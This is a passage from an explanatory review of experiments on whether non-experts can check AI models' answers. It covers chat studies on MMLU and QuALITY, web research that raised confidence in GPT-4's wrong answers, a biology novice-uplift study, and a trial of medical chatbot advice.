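*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed these conversations to see whether people who questioned the model more were more likely to answer correctly. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. The odds of a correct answer were 7% lower with each extra message (odds ratio 0.93), and 15% lower in a second, unpublished dataset from Bowman and colleagues' group (odds ratio 0.85).

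For someone with a 75% chance of being right (odds of three to one), five extra messages would be associated with a 68% chance at an odds ratio of 0.93 per message, and a 57% chance at 0.85. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right than people who never did.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the pair's success on MMLU comes from a simple strategy in which the person answers the question if they know the answer and defers to the model if they don't. This strategy doesn't require a long conversation.

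Question difficulty could explain the pattern instead. People will talk to the model for longer when a question is hard, and they are more likely to get a hard question wrong however long they talk. The reported tests don't account for difficulty, although four people answered each question, so one could compare long and short conversations about the same question. The tests also treat some 400 conversations as independent observations, when these came from four people and 100 questions. The original result (p = 0.016) might not remain significant under a stricter test, but the replication result is much stronger.

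On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relation between a conversation's length and its result. In the original data, the averages were nearly identical, at 4.53 messages before a right answer and 4.54 before a wrong one. The replication is less clear, because its odds ratio of 0.87 is almost the same as the one for MMLU. Conversations in the replication varied little in length, perhaps because of the five-minute limit, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

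### How well would people do by deferring?

Neither paper calculates what the simple strategy would score, but the published figures are enough to do it. Suppose that people know the answers to a share $k$ of the MMLU questions and guess evenly among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572$$

which gives $k = 0.429$. Now give them the model, and suppose that they keep the answers they know and copy the model's answer wherever they would have guessed. If the model is right on a share $a$ of those questions, the pair's accuracy is

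$$k + (1-k)\,a$$

With $a = 0.572$, the model's accuracy when asked directly, this comes to 75.6%. The observed figure was 75.4%.

So people could have produced the whole improvement just by knowing which questions they could answer themselves, without telling a good answer from a bad one.

The match is less impressive than it looks, since it depends on which accuracy one takes for the model.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
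|---|---|---|
| Share of answers people know ($k$) | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| Predicted, copying the model's direct answer | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Predicted, copying its best-method answer | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants couldn't use the best method because they had no second model to choose among 20 attempts. But many asked the model to reason in steps, so its answers were probably more than 57.2% accurate. If so, the rule predicts more than 75.6%, and people did a little worse than they could have by deferring. On QuALITY, the prediction is almost five points too low when based on the direct answers and about right when based on the best-method answers.

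The way Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone adds to the doubt, because they took whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely, without letting it write an explanation first. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared this kind of test with one in which the model answers freely, as it would for a user. For the two newer models in that study, the letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. If the same holds for the older model, its score of 57.2% is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers participants saw.

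The calculation makes other assumptions that are probably false. It treats people as either knowing an answer or having no idea, when many will have had a hunch or a misconception. It also assumes that people know which of their answers are reliable, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others, though obscure questions are likely to be harder for both people and the model.

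Without that last assumption, people may have provided some real oversight. If the model was right on only half of the questions that people didn't know, deferring to it would give 71.5%. To reach the observed 75.4%, people would have had to catch and correct about one in seven of the model's mistakes on those questions. The experiment can't distinguish this from plain deferral with independent errors. Figures based on 100 questions could also easily be several points off, so the agreement to within 0.2 points is partly a coincidence.

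Under this rule, the pair's lead over the model alone is $k(1-a)$. With the 2022 figures, the lead is 18 points. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it would be about two points, even if people still knew 43% of the answers and the errors were independent. The lead would disappear if the model correctly answered every question that its users could. Recchia and colleagues give this as their reason for doubting that the MMLU result will hold for stronger models.

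### When people know almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment to see how people do when they can't rely on their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks. The researchers had planned to screen out people with relevant experience, but too few screened people took part, so they opened the study to other UK users of the site. This change made little difference, since unaided accuracy was 55%, just above the 50% that guessing would give.

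In the introduction to this study, the model with the known 75% accuracy is GPT-4. But according to the methods section, participants talked to GPT-3.5, and according to the appendix, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to choose the questions and write arguments about them. The results are therefore almost certainly about GPT-3.5.

The researchers gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the model answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and passed on the earlier experiment's advice about asking for specific facts, resetting the conversation and putting each option as a true-or-false question. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. They spent about seven minutes on each question and were not allowed to use the web.

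After the conversation, 71% of their answers were correct, a big improvement on 55% but significantly worse than the model's own 75%, which they could have matched by always copying the model's answers. By the calculation above, somebody who knew a tenth of the answers and copied the rest would have scored 77.5%.

The shortfall came from people overruling the model when it was right. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and people got 72 of those right. The 71% average implies that they got about 473 of the other 576 right, so they gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model and lost about 103.

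Even the 72 don't amount to much. A coin would have got 96 of those 192 questions right, so talking to the model probably made people worse on the questions where it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and sorted them by how the person had reached the right answer:

- In 20, the model changed its mind and argued for the correct answer during the conversation.
- In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, or put together what it had said in reply to different questions, or both.
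- The remaining 12 included people who learned nothing useful from the model, people who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one who looked the answer up against the rules and one who already knew it.

The 40 cases look most like successful oversight. But each question had only two options, so a person who stopped believing the model after a contradiction could get the right answer by choosing the other option, without understanding the question. A model can also contradict itself about something it first got right. The researchers didn't sort the 100 or so cases in which people rejected a correct answer, so we can't say how often contradictions led them to do so.

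### Reading the case for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments written by the model, one for each option. These participants moved less towards the model's answer. Somebody who started at 50% would on average have ended up 74% confident in the model's answer if they had read the arguments, and 83% if they had not.

When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The planned test found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by about 16 points.

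The arguments might have helped by lowering participants' trust in the model, since a good case for the other answer gave them a reason to doubt the one the model preferred. But the facts or the reasoning in the arguments could also explain the improvement, and the design can't separate these effects, just as a worked argument alone wouldn't have distinguished Ruth from Tom.

The experiment also measured reasoning more directly, through tests of numeracy, formal logic and resistance to trick questions, and a long puzzle. If poor reasoning were the main obstacle, good reasoners should have done clearly better with the model. Accuracy was correlated with numeracy (r = 0.25) and logic (r = 0.15) but not with the other two measures, and numeracy did not predict any of the main outcomes in the fuller statistical models. This is only mild evidence that general reasoning ability was not the main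 obstacle, because four questions give a very rough measure of a person's accuracy, which weakens any correlation, and because skill at logic puzzles may have little to do with following a legal argument.

Effort could matter too. Half of the participants knew about a possible £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect. They would have earned it only if an AI system that imitated their questioning improved its own accuracy by ten points, which never happened. This incentive was very different from paying participants for correct answers.

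### A larger study of maths, physics and moral questions

In the meta-analysis of 106 studies, human-AI combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either the AI or the people alone when the people were better. GPT-3.5's 20-point lead over the law and medicine participants fits the first pattern. The QuALITY result doesn't, since the model was ten points better than the people alone, but people working with it still did better than the model. This may be because they could check the model against the text.

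Chang and colleagues tested people on a much larger share of MMLU than Bowman and colleagues had. They recruited 650 people through Prolific for their main study, which together with two pilots produced 7,336 conversations about 396 questions in maths, physics and moral judgement. Participants talked to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

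On the maths questions, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than they had alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o did by itself. One reason is that people put the questions in their own words and left out details, whereas the benchmark gives the model the full question and all the options. People using Llama did not do significantly worse on maths than Llama alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that vague questions still led to some wrong answers, but that people made up for this by spotting some of Llama's errors, which were more common than GPT-4o's.

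Some people evidently can find mistakes in a model's mathematical reasoning. That may be easier than checking a claim about a 1939 experiment, because each step of a calculation is on the screen and can be checked without an outside source. But in the pilots, most people found the college-level questions too difficult and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion.

The results for individual questions suggest that deferral doesn't fully explain the pair's accuracy. If people used the model only in the way the calculation assumes, the pair's accuracy on a question would depend only on how often people get it right alone and how often the model does. Chang and colleagues' predictions from those two numbers correlated with the real accuracies at only 0.55 to 0.63. Some of the scatter is noise, and some arises because their straight-line fit couldn't capture the deferral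 rule exactly. The rest must come from what happened in the conversations.

Half of the participants had to answer each question themselves before they could talk to the model, and the other half could go straight to it. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than people using Llama when they went straight to the model, and only five points higher when they answered first. The choice of model seems to have mattered less once people had committed to an answer. If so, answering first would protect people from a bad model but also reduce how much they gain from a good one.

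## Non-experts checking a model's answer by research

People who could only talk to a model had little way of checking what it told them about law or medicine. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people a model's answer and about 20 minutes per question to check it on the web. If the people in the chat experiments had failed mainly because they couldn't look things up, people with web access should have caught many more of the model's mistakes.

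Checking the model's answers doesn't seem to have improved accuracy. The two main groups scored 74% and 73%, and accepting every answer without checking would have given a score of 75%.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used Upwork, a hiring website, to recruit 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a short version of the task reliably. Each person answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The law questions came from a guide to the American bar exam, and the surgery questions came from a surgery textbook. The researchers reworded these questions, added irrelevant details and checked that a Google search for the new version didn't bring up the original. Experts confirmed that each question still had a clear answer.

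For each question, participants went through four steps:

1. They gave a probability for each option, before seeing any AI answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, with its step-by-step reasoning, and gave their probabilities again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and recorded their screens. The rules forbade ChatGPT and similar tools.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

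GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) was right on nine of the 12 questions in each subject. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. In this set-up, called open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses, and the evaluator decides whether to accept it. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its answer in the chat experiment, but GPT-4 couldn't because participants couldn't talk to it.

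A random half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Each question came with a note on its importance.

### Accuracy and confidence

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant's final probability for it was above 50%. They recruited participants in two waves and changed some of the rules in between.

| | Without research questions | With research questions |
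|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 74% | 72% |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 74% | 75% |
| Both waves | 74% | 73% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.19). The experiment could reliably detect a gain of four questions out of 48, so it might have missed a smaller benefit, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

According to the published charts, the probability people gave that GPT-4's answer was right rose during their research, even when the answer was wrong. The paper gives no figures for this rise, but its other statistics allow an estimate of the total change between the first and last probabilities. These statistics are in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.1 for 75%.

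Without the research questions, the log-odds that people gave the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average. Let $r$ be the rise in the log-odds of GPT-4's answer when it was right, and $w$ the rise when it was wrong. A rise towards a wrong answer is a fall for the correct one, and GPT-4 was right three times in four, so

$$0.75\,r - 0.25\,w = 1.17$$

Another analysis in the paper gives an estimate of 0.72 for $r - w$. Together, the two estimates imply $r \approx 1.98$ and $w \approx 1.26$. Someone who started at 50% confidence would end up about 88% confident in GPT-4's right answers and 78% confident in its wrong ones.

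People distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but usually not enough to reject the wrong ones. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 was right three times in four would have been 75% confident in every answer. After 20 minutes of research, people were no less confident in the wrong answers than that.

For people who had the research questions, the same calculation gives 85% and 78%. The questions seem to have made people slightly less sure of right answers but no less sure of wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues report the same pattern from their own analysis.

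### What changed between the waves

In Wave 1, people with the research questions did significantly worse than people without them (p = 0.027). In Wave 2 they did slightly better, though not significantly (p = 0.54). Several changes could explain this:

- **Pay.** Everyone earned $17.50 per question. Wave 2 participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, or up to $675.
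- **Spare time.** Participants in Wave 1 who finished early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer. In Wave 2 they could stop once they felt that more research wouldn't help.
- **The timer.** The instructions for Wave 1 had people start the timer before reading anything. In Wave 2 they started it afterwards.
- **Written reasons.** Wave 1 participants could earn $100 for explaining all their answers. Wave 2 participants had to explain them.

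In Wave 1, people with six research questions had more to read, which left them less time on the timer to search. That alone could have lowered their scores by about one question.

The difference between the waves could also be luck. A rough calculation from the published means and p-values suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The researchers made all the changes at once, and the waves contained different people, so the results can't show which change mattered, if any did.

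Wave 2 provides some evidence that lack of effort wasn't the main reason people failed. It offered a bonus for correct answers, but people without the research questions scored 74% in both waves, and confidence in wrong answers still rose during research in Wave 2.

### How a search can support a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. This differs from missing a fact or missing reasoning, because a person with confirmation bias may find the decisive fact but give it too little weight, or may be able to work out the answer but spend the time looking for support for the model's answer instead. It also differs from Ines's mistake of accepting an answer without checking it, because a biased researcher checks the answer at length and becomes more confident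 in it as a result.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this might happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Option A was "ca lo mronunsla mi lo ka klaku ku po'o kakne", and option B replaced *klaku* with *krixa*. GPT-4 chose A on the grounds that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". An online Lojban dictionary defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, which fits GPT-4's explanation. For anyone who doesn't speak Lojban, these meanings are missing facts that a dictionary can supply, and GPT-4's two high-priority research questions were about them.

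Another of its research questions was whether *ca lo mronunsla mi* means "At the funeral, I". Checking this doesn't help a participant choose, because both options begin with those words. Suppose she is 75% confident in A, which is odds of three to one. Confirming the opening words should leave those odds unchanged. If she instead treats the discovery as support for GPT-4 and doubles the odds, she reaches six to one, or 86%. Two more true but irrelevant confirmations, treated the same way, take her to 24 to one, or 96%.

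On this question the extra confidence would probably do no harm, since the dictionary seems to support A. But a wrong answer from GPT-4 will also contain many true statements, and confirming those would strengthen a false belief. The Wave 1 instructions may have encouraged such checking by telling people to spend spare minutes on GPT-4's reasons. Wave 2 dropped that instruction, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

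Looking up a word is easier than judging a construction. GPT-4 also suggested checking whether *lo ka … ku po'o kakne* is a correct way to say "can only …". Both options contain that construction too, so checking it wouldn't help the participant choose between them. If the options had contained the same words in a different order, as they did in the chat experiment's Lojban questions, a dictionary would have returned the same entries for both. The participant would have had to find the relevant grammar rule, which is a fact, and then work out whether each sentence obeys it, which is reasoning.

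The rise could also have an explanation other than confirmation bias. GPT-4 learned from text on the web, so some of its mistakes may come from pages that would also mislead an unbiased person. The best check would be to compare how people who never saw GPT-4's answer did on the 12 questions it got wrong. The experiment included a few such people, but the paper reports only their overall scores.

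*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. It focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Raters working without help were right 67.3% of the time. Seeing search results and quotations selected by the fact-checker raised this to 73.3%, and did not detectably lower accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The benefit of the quotations suggests that missing facts caused some of the raters' errors, while the harm done by wrong verdicts fits Recchia and colleagues'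 explanation. But the quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the raters had more practice. The task was also more like looking up *klaku* than settling a question of contract law, because raters checked one factual sentence at a time.

### Ten people who searched without an AI answer

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to answer the same 48 questions by web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers or its research questions. They averaged 73%, compared with 73% and 74% for the two main groups. Corrected for guessing, their score was 0.46, compared with 0.12 for the non-experts who took GPQA with web access, but the two question sets are too different to compare closely.

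Individual scores varied widely. The two best searchers scored 89.6% and 87.5% (43 and 42 of 48 questions), higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The two worst scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than 98% of those people.

This group's results are best treated with a lot of caution, as a reason to run a proper comparison. The group had only ten people, so the true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The researchers did not assign people to the group at random, so its members may have differed from the others in ability or background. They also had not planned for the group in their preregistration, the public record of methods and analyses that they filed in advance.

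Luck is unlikely to explain both of the top scores. If all ten people had the same 73% chance of answering each question correctly, each would have only about a 1.3% chance of scoring 42 or more. The two top scorers were probably better at the task than the others, but we don't know why. Of the 116 people in the whole experiment, 16 had worked in or studied medicine, ten had worked in or studied law, and three had learned a constructed language such as Esperanto. The paper doesn't report whether the two top scorers were among them. In the main groups, such experience did not significantly predict how well people did.

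The spread of scores also suggests that GPT-4's answers strongly influenced people. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points among the ten searchers but only four among people who saw GPT-4's answer without research questions. If those people had each had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. One would expect scores this tightly bunched, and this close to 75%, if most people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 on most questions.

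Seeing the answer may therefore have helped poor researchers and held back good ones. Nobody in the main experiment reached 87.5%, although a participant could have done so by accepting all 36 of GPT-4's correct answers and catching six of its 12 mistakes. If the groups were comparable and GPT-4's answers made no difference, the chance that the top two of 116 people would both come from the group of ten is about 0.7%. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one would think to make this comparison only after seeing the scores, and the groups may not have been comparable.

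### What the web could supply

The top scores suggest that most of the errors were not due to facts being impossible to find online. Allowing for lucky guesses, the best searcher probably worked out about 38 of the 48 questions, and the next best about 36. They may have already known some of what they needed, but they must have found the rest on the web.

GPT-4 got 12 questions wrong. The best searcher made five mistakes in all, so that person got at least seven of those 12 right, and about 11 if the mistakes were spread evenly across all the questions. Seven out of 12 is hardly better than tossing a coin, so this is firm evidence only if the true number is well above seven.

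Other people could still have been missing facts because, like Ruth, they didn't know what to look for. The searchers who scored 50% and 58% could search the same web as those who scored nearly 90%. Recordings of the lower scorers' screens might show where they went wrong, but the researchers used them for another purpose.

To test whether a model could learn from the best searchers, the researchers trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on records of 72 searches by the top two. They then had it write imaginary search records for 362 new questions before answering them. This did no better than asking GPT-4o for the answer directly. The model wasn't actually searching, so it couldn't have found any new facts.

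In another test with real web searches, a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke its own answer into separate factual claims, a second system looked up each claim, and Claude then gave a final verdict. This didn't improve accuracy either. Missing reasoning could explain the result, because checking facts one at a time can't catch an error in how they fit together. But Claude might have chosen the wrong claims to check, like the opening words of the Lojban sentence.

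### Other explanations

Recchia and colleagues suggest several reasons why the research questions didn't help. One is that law, surgery and Lojban are too specialised for a beginner to make much progress in 20 minutes, even with guidance. The two best searchers were exceptions, but this may have been true for most participants. Even so, it wouldn't show whether they lacked facts or reasoning, because they might have needed the time to learn unfamiliar terms or to learn how a lawyer applies a rule to a case. In Wave 2, participants could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

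The research questions may also have been poor. GPT-4 wrote 72 of them for the 12 questions it got wrong, and experts judged only 28 (39%) likely to point a non-expert in a helpful direction. The experts approved of about half of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, so its priorities were a modest guide. Each of the 12 questions had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had to work out which suggestions were useful, which takes some knowledge of the subject, just as choosing a search term does.

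Even good suggestions could have distracted people who worked through the list instead of following their own line of thought. Some of these freelancers may also have put in little effort, although the researchers chose them more carefully than the participants in the chat experiment. At least one person had someone else do the work, which the rules allowed.

These findings don't rule out better ways of helping people check a model. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

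Recchia and colleagues don't report accuracy by subject, though it would help separate the causes. If people caught GPT-4's mistakes on Lojban vocabulary but not on contract law, that would suggest they could fill in missing facts but still struggled to apply a rule. Someone may be able to calculate accuracy by subject from the study's public code and data, but with only three wrong GPT-4 answers per subject, one unusual question could change the result considerably.

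## Novices equipped with strong models

In Recchia and colleagues' web experiment, people had about 20 minutes to check one fixed answer from GPT-4. Later studies have given novices stronger models, let them choose what to ask, and sometimes allowed them hours for a single question.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with strong models did far better on expert biology questions than novices with only the web. But the assisted novices often did worse than the models alone. Missing facts and missing reasoning can't easily explain that, because the models could supply both.

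### How the biology study worked

Participants worked on eight sets of questions and tasks, either with AI models and the web or with the web alone. There were two groups of people:

- Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written questions from six of the sets over two months. Each person alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next.
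- Another 47 people had a background in science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM) and could program. They worked on the two sets of long coding tasks. Each person was in only one condition and typically did one task.

Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on four of the written sets. The other two sets allowed 4 and 6 hours, and the coding tasks allowed 5 and 13 hours. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes and could stop early if they were no longer making progress.

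The models included o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The study added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web before writing. These were leading models in mid-2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The web-only participants had to avoid even the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results.

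The task tested more than the ability to judge answers, because participants had to produce their own. But anyone who asked a model still had to decide whether to believe its answer, and anyone who got different answers from two models had to choose between them.

### How much the models helped

Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The 4.16 behaves as an odds ratio, and the paper labels its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 and converting back to a probability gives

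$$0.053 \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18$$

An accuracy of 18% is consistent with the reported figure, since the 5% is rounded. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16-fold, it would have reached about 21%.

The two percentages are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between questions, which is presumably why they are lower than most of the raw scores on individual sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, web-only novices scored 5.1% and assisted novices 27.7%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%.

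Both tests are harder to guess than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Somebody who flipped a coin for each statement would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time. On the virology test, then, web-only novices did little better than guessing, even with up to 90 minutes to search. The possible explanations are the same as for the non-experts who failed on GPQA. More time would probably not have helped much, since the web-only scores hardly changed over the course of a task, while the assisted novices' scores rose on most of the sets.

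Assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. They led by 27.7% to 22.2% on the virology test and by 41.3% to 31.0% on the human pathogen test, but trailed by 25.3% to 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The experts could use the web but not models, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, compared with the novices' 90. More time might have raised the experts' scores, but it can't be the whole reason for the novices' lead, because web-only novices had the same 90 minutes and scored far below the experts.

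Participants with models were more confident than those with only web access, and their confidence predicted their accuracy somewhat better, but they were still much too confident. When they said they were 100% certain, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for web-only participants who said the same.

### Did the models supply facts or reasoning?

A model usually supplies facts and reasoning in the same reply, like the worked argument that would have helped both Ruth and Tom. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from 5% to 17% came from the facts and how much came from the reasoning.

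Participants' own reports don't show whether the models supplied missing facts or missing reasoning either. After each task, participants said which kind of help from the models had been most useful. Explanations of concepts came first at 35%, followed by finding information at 25% and detecting errors at 12%. But an explanation of a concept contains both facts and an account of how they fit together.

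Web-only participants described both kinds of difficulty in their notes. One said that the resources they found were far too complex to understand and that a model could have explained the terms more simply. Another missed having someone to check the logic of their deductions. Zhang and colleagues chose these notes at random, one per task set, so the notes show that both problems occurred but not how common either was.

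The longest coding task comes closer to separating the causes, because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Web-only participants scored 58.2% and assisted participants 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it. If so, much of the models' help elsewhere may have been in finding information, and participants could do much of the reasoning themselves once they had the right source.

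This is the study's best evidence that novices were missing facts, but it is fairly weak:

- Only about 15 people did the task, and all of them had STEM backgrounds. They may have been better at this kind of reasoning than the people who answered the written questions.
- A scientific paper contains arguments and methods as well as facts, so it may also have supplied some of the reasoning.
- No group did the task without the paper. The comparison is therefore with other tasks, which differed in many ways. On one shorter coding task, models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%, but on another both groups scored zero.
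- The instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the researchers had to grade one part on seven criteria in place of ten.

### Why assisted novices did worse than the models

The researchers also tested the models alone. On two of the question sets below, the models did much better than the novices who could consult them.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
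| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, is too small to mean much. The study used only 18 of its questions, so the lead amounts to about one question. A few participants had also found some of these questions posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

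The shortfall on molecular biology and LAB-Bench differs from Ruth's and Tom's failures because a correct answer was available from the model. The participant either never got the model to give it or didn't accept it. If novices were right only when the model would have been, they ended up with about half of the correct answers available to them on molecular biology and 70% on LAB-Bench. If they also got some questions right that the model would have missed, the share is lower.

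These figures probably exaggerate what people threw away. The model scores for these two sets appear to belong to whichever model did best, and participants couldn't know in advance which one that would be. The strict marking on molecular biology also makes small changes expensive. Suppose that a question has five statements and the model has judged them all correctly. A participant who overrules it on one statement in eight will leave the whole answer intact with probability

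$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^5 \approx 0.51$$

A fairly modest amount of independence could therefore have halved the score, but it can't explain the shortfall on LAB-Bench, where each question has a single correct option.

Zhang and colleagues think that people may have fallen short partly because they relied too little on the models. They report that people who deferred more tended to score higher, but give no figures. That pattern would make sense, because someone who would be right 5% of the time alone would do better by copying a model that is right half the time.

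Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model classify what participants wrote about their work. Of those with models, 80.5% had at some point asked for the answer outright, 83.1% had tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. The paper describes these as shares of its 57 participants, but the percentages fit whole numbers out of 77, so they may be shares of something other than people.

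Many people evidently both asked for the answer and tried to verify it. But the percentages don't show whether checking caught mistakes or led people to abandon correct answers, as often happened in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment. Most of those answering the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for accuracy, so some may have checked only superficially.

One result suggests, but only weakly, that people with models were better at catching errors. The paper's estimate is that access to models raised the share of responses that mentioned correcting a major error by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 6 to 67 points. But 16.9% of assisted participants ever mentioned such a correction, compared with 10.3% of web-only participants, and it is hard to see how both the estimate and these percentages could be right. The errors may also have been the participants'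 own.

Participants' conversations with the models were logged. A count of how many conversations that ended in a wrong answer also contained the correct one would show whether people more often failed to get the correct answer or failed to accept it. A medical study offers some evidence on this.

### Lay people with medical questions

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

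The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which reproduces the journal publisher's news release, gives these results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. A GP who worked on the study makes the stronger claim, in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that chatbot users were less likely to identify the right condition than people without a chatbot.

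The gap is about 60 points for naming conditions and 12 points for choosing what to do. One possible reason for the difference is that people can often tell that they should see a doctor without knowing what is wrong. The models were also much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming a condition, so people had less accuracy to lose by not following their advice.

Some of the gap arose because people didn't tell the models enough. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. According to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article reprinted by CNA, this kind of user error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested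 indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

Small differences in wording mattered too. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two people whose scenario was a bleed on the brain. Both told the model about a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also reported the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly said to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

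These participants had every fact about the patient, and the models evidently had the medical knowledge, since they did so well when given the whole scenario. But the participants didn't know which details mattered. This is a missing fact similar to Ruth's, and an awkward one, because someone who doesn't know that a detail is important has no reason to mention it. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted by CNA, says that it takes a lot of thought and experience to work out which parts of a case to give the model. Participants could have avoided the problem by copying in the whole scenario, but a real patient has no such text to copy. The 94.9% therefore partly reflects the work of the doctors who had already written down the relevant details.

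In other conversations, the model produced the right answer and the person didn't use it. According to the GP's account in Business Standard, the chatbots frequently mentioned the right condition, but participants did not always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer. Bean and colleagues add that the models often mixed good and bad advice, and that people struggled to tell them apart. Choosing among a model's suggestions is the simplest form of the evaluator's task. The published accounts don't show whether people failed because they lacked medical facts or because they couldn't work out which condition fitted the symptoms. Overlooking a diagnosis is better described as poor use of the model than as either of these.

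The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. The models are also old. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Those questions should help when the user leaves out a detail, such as where the pain is, but they would help less when the user has to choose between three plausible diagnoses.

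### When an explanation helped people beat the model

People sometimes do better than the model they consult. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 60% of the questions. Participants received one of four kinds of support, and only those who read explanations written by a language model scored above 60%.

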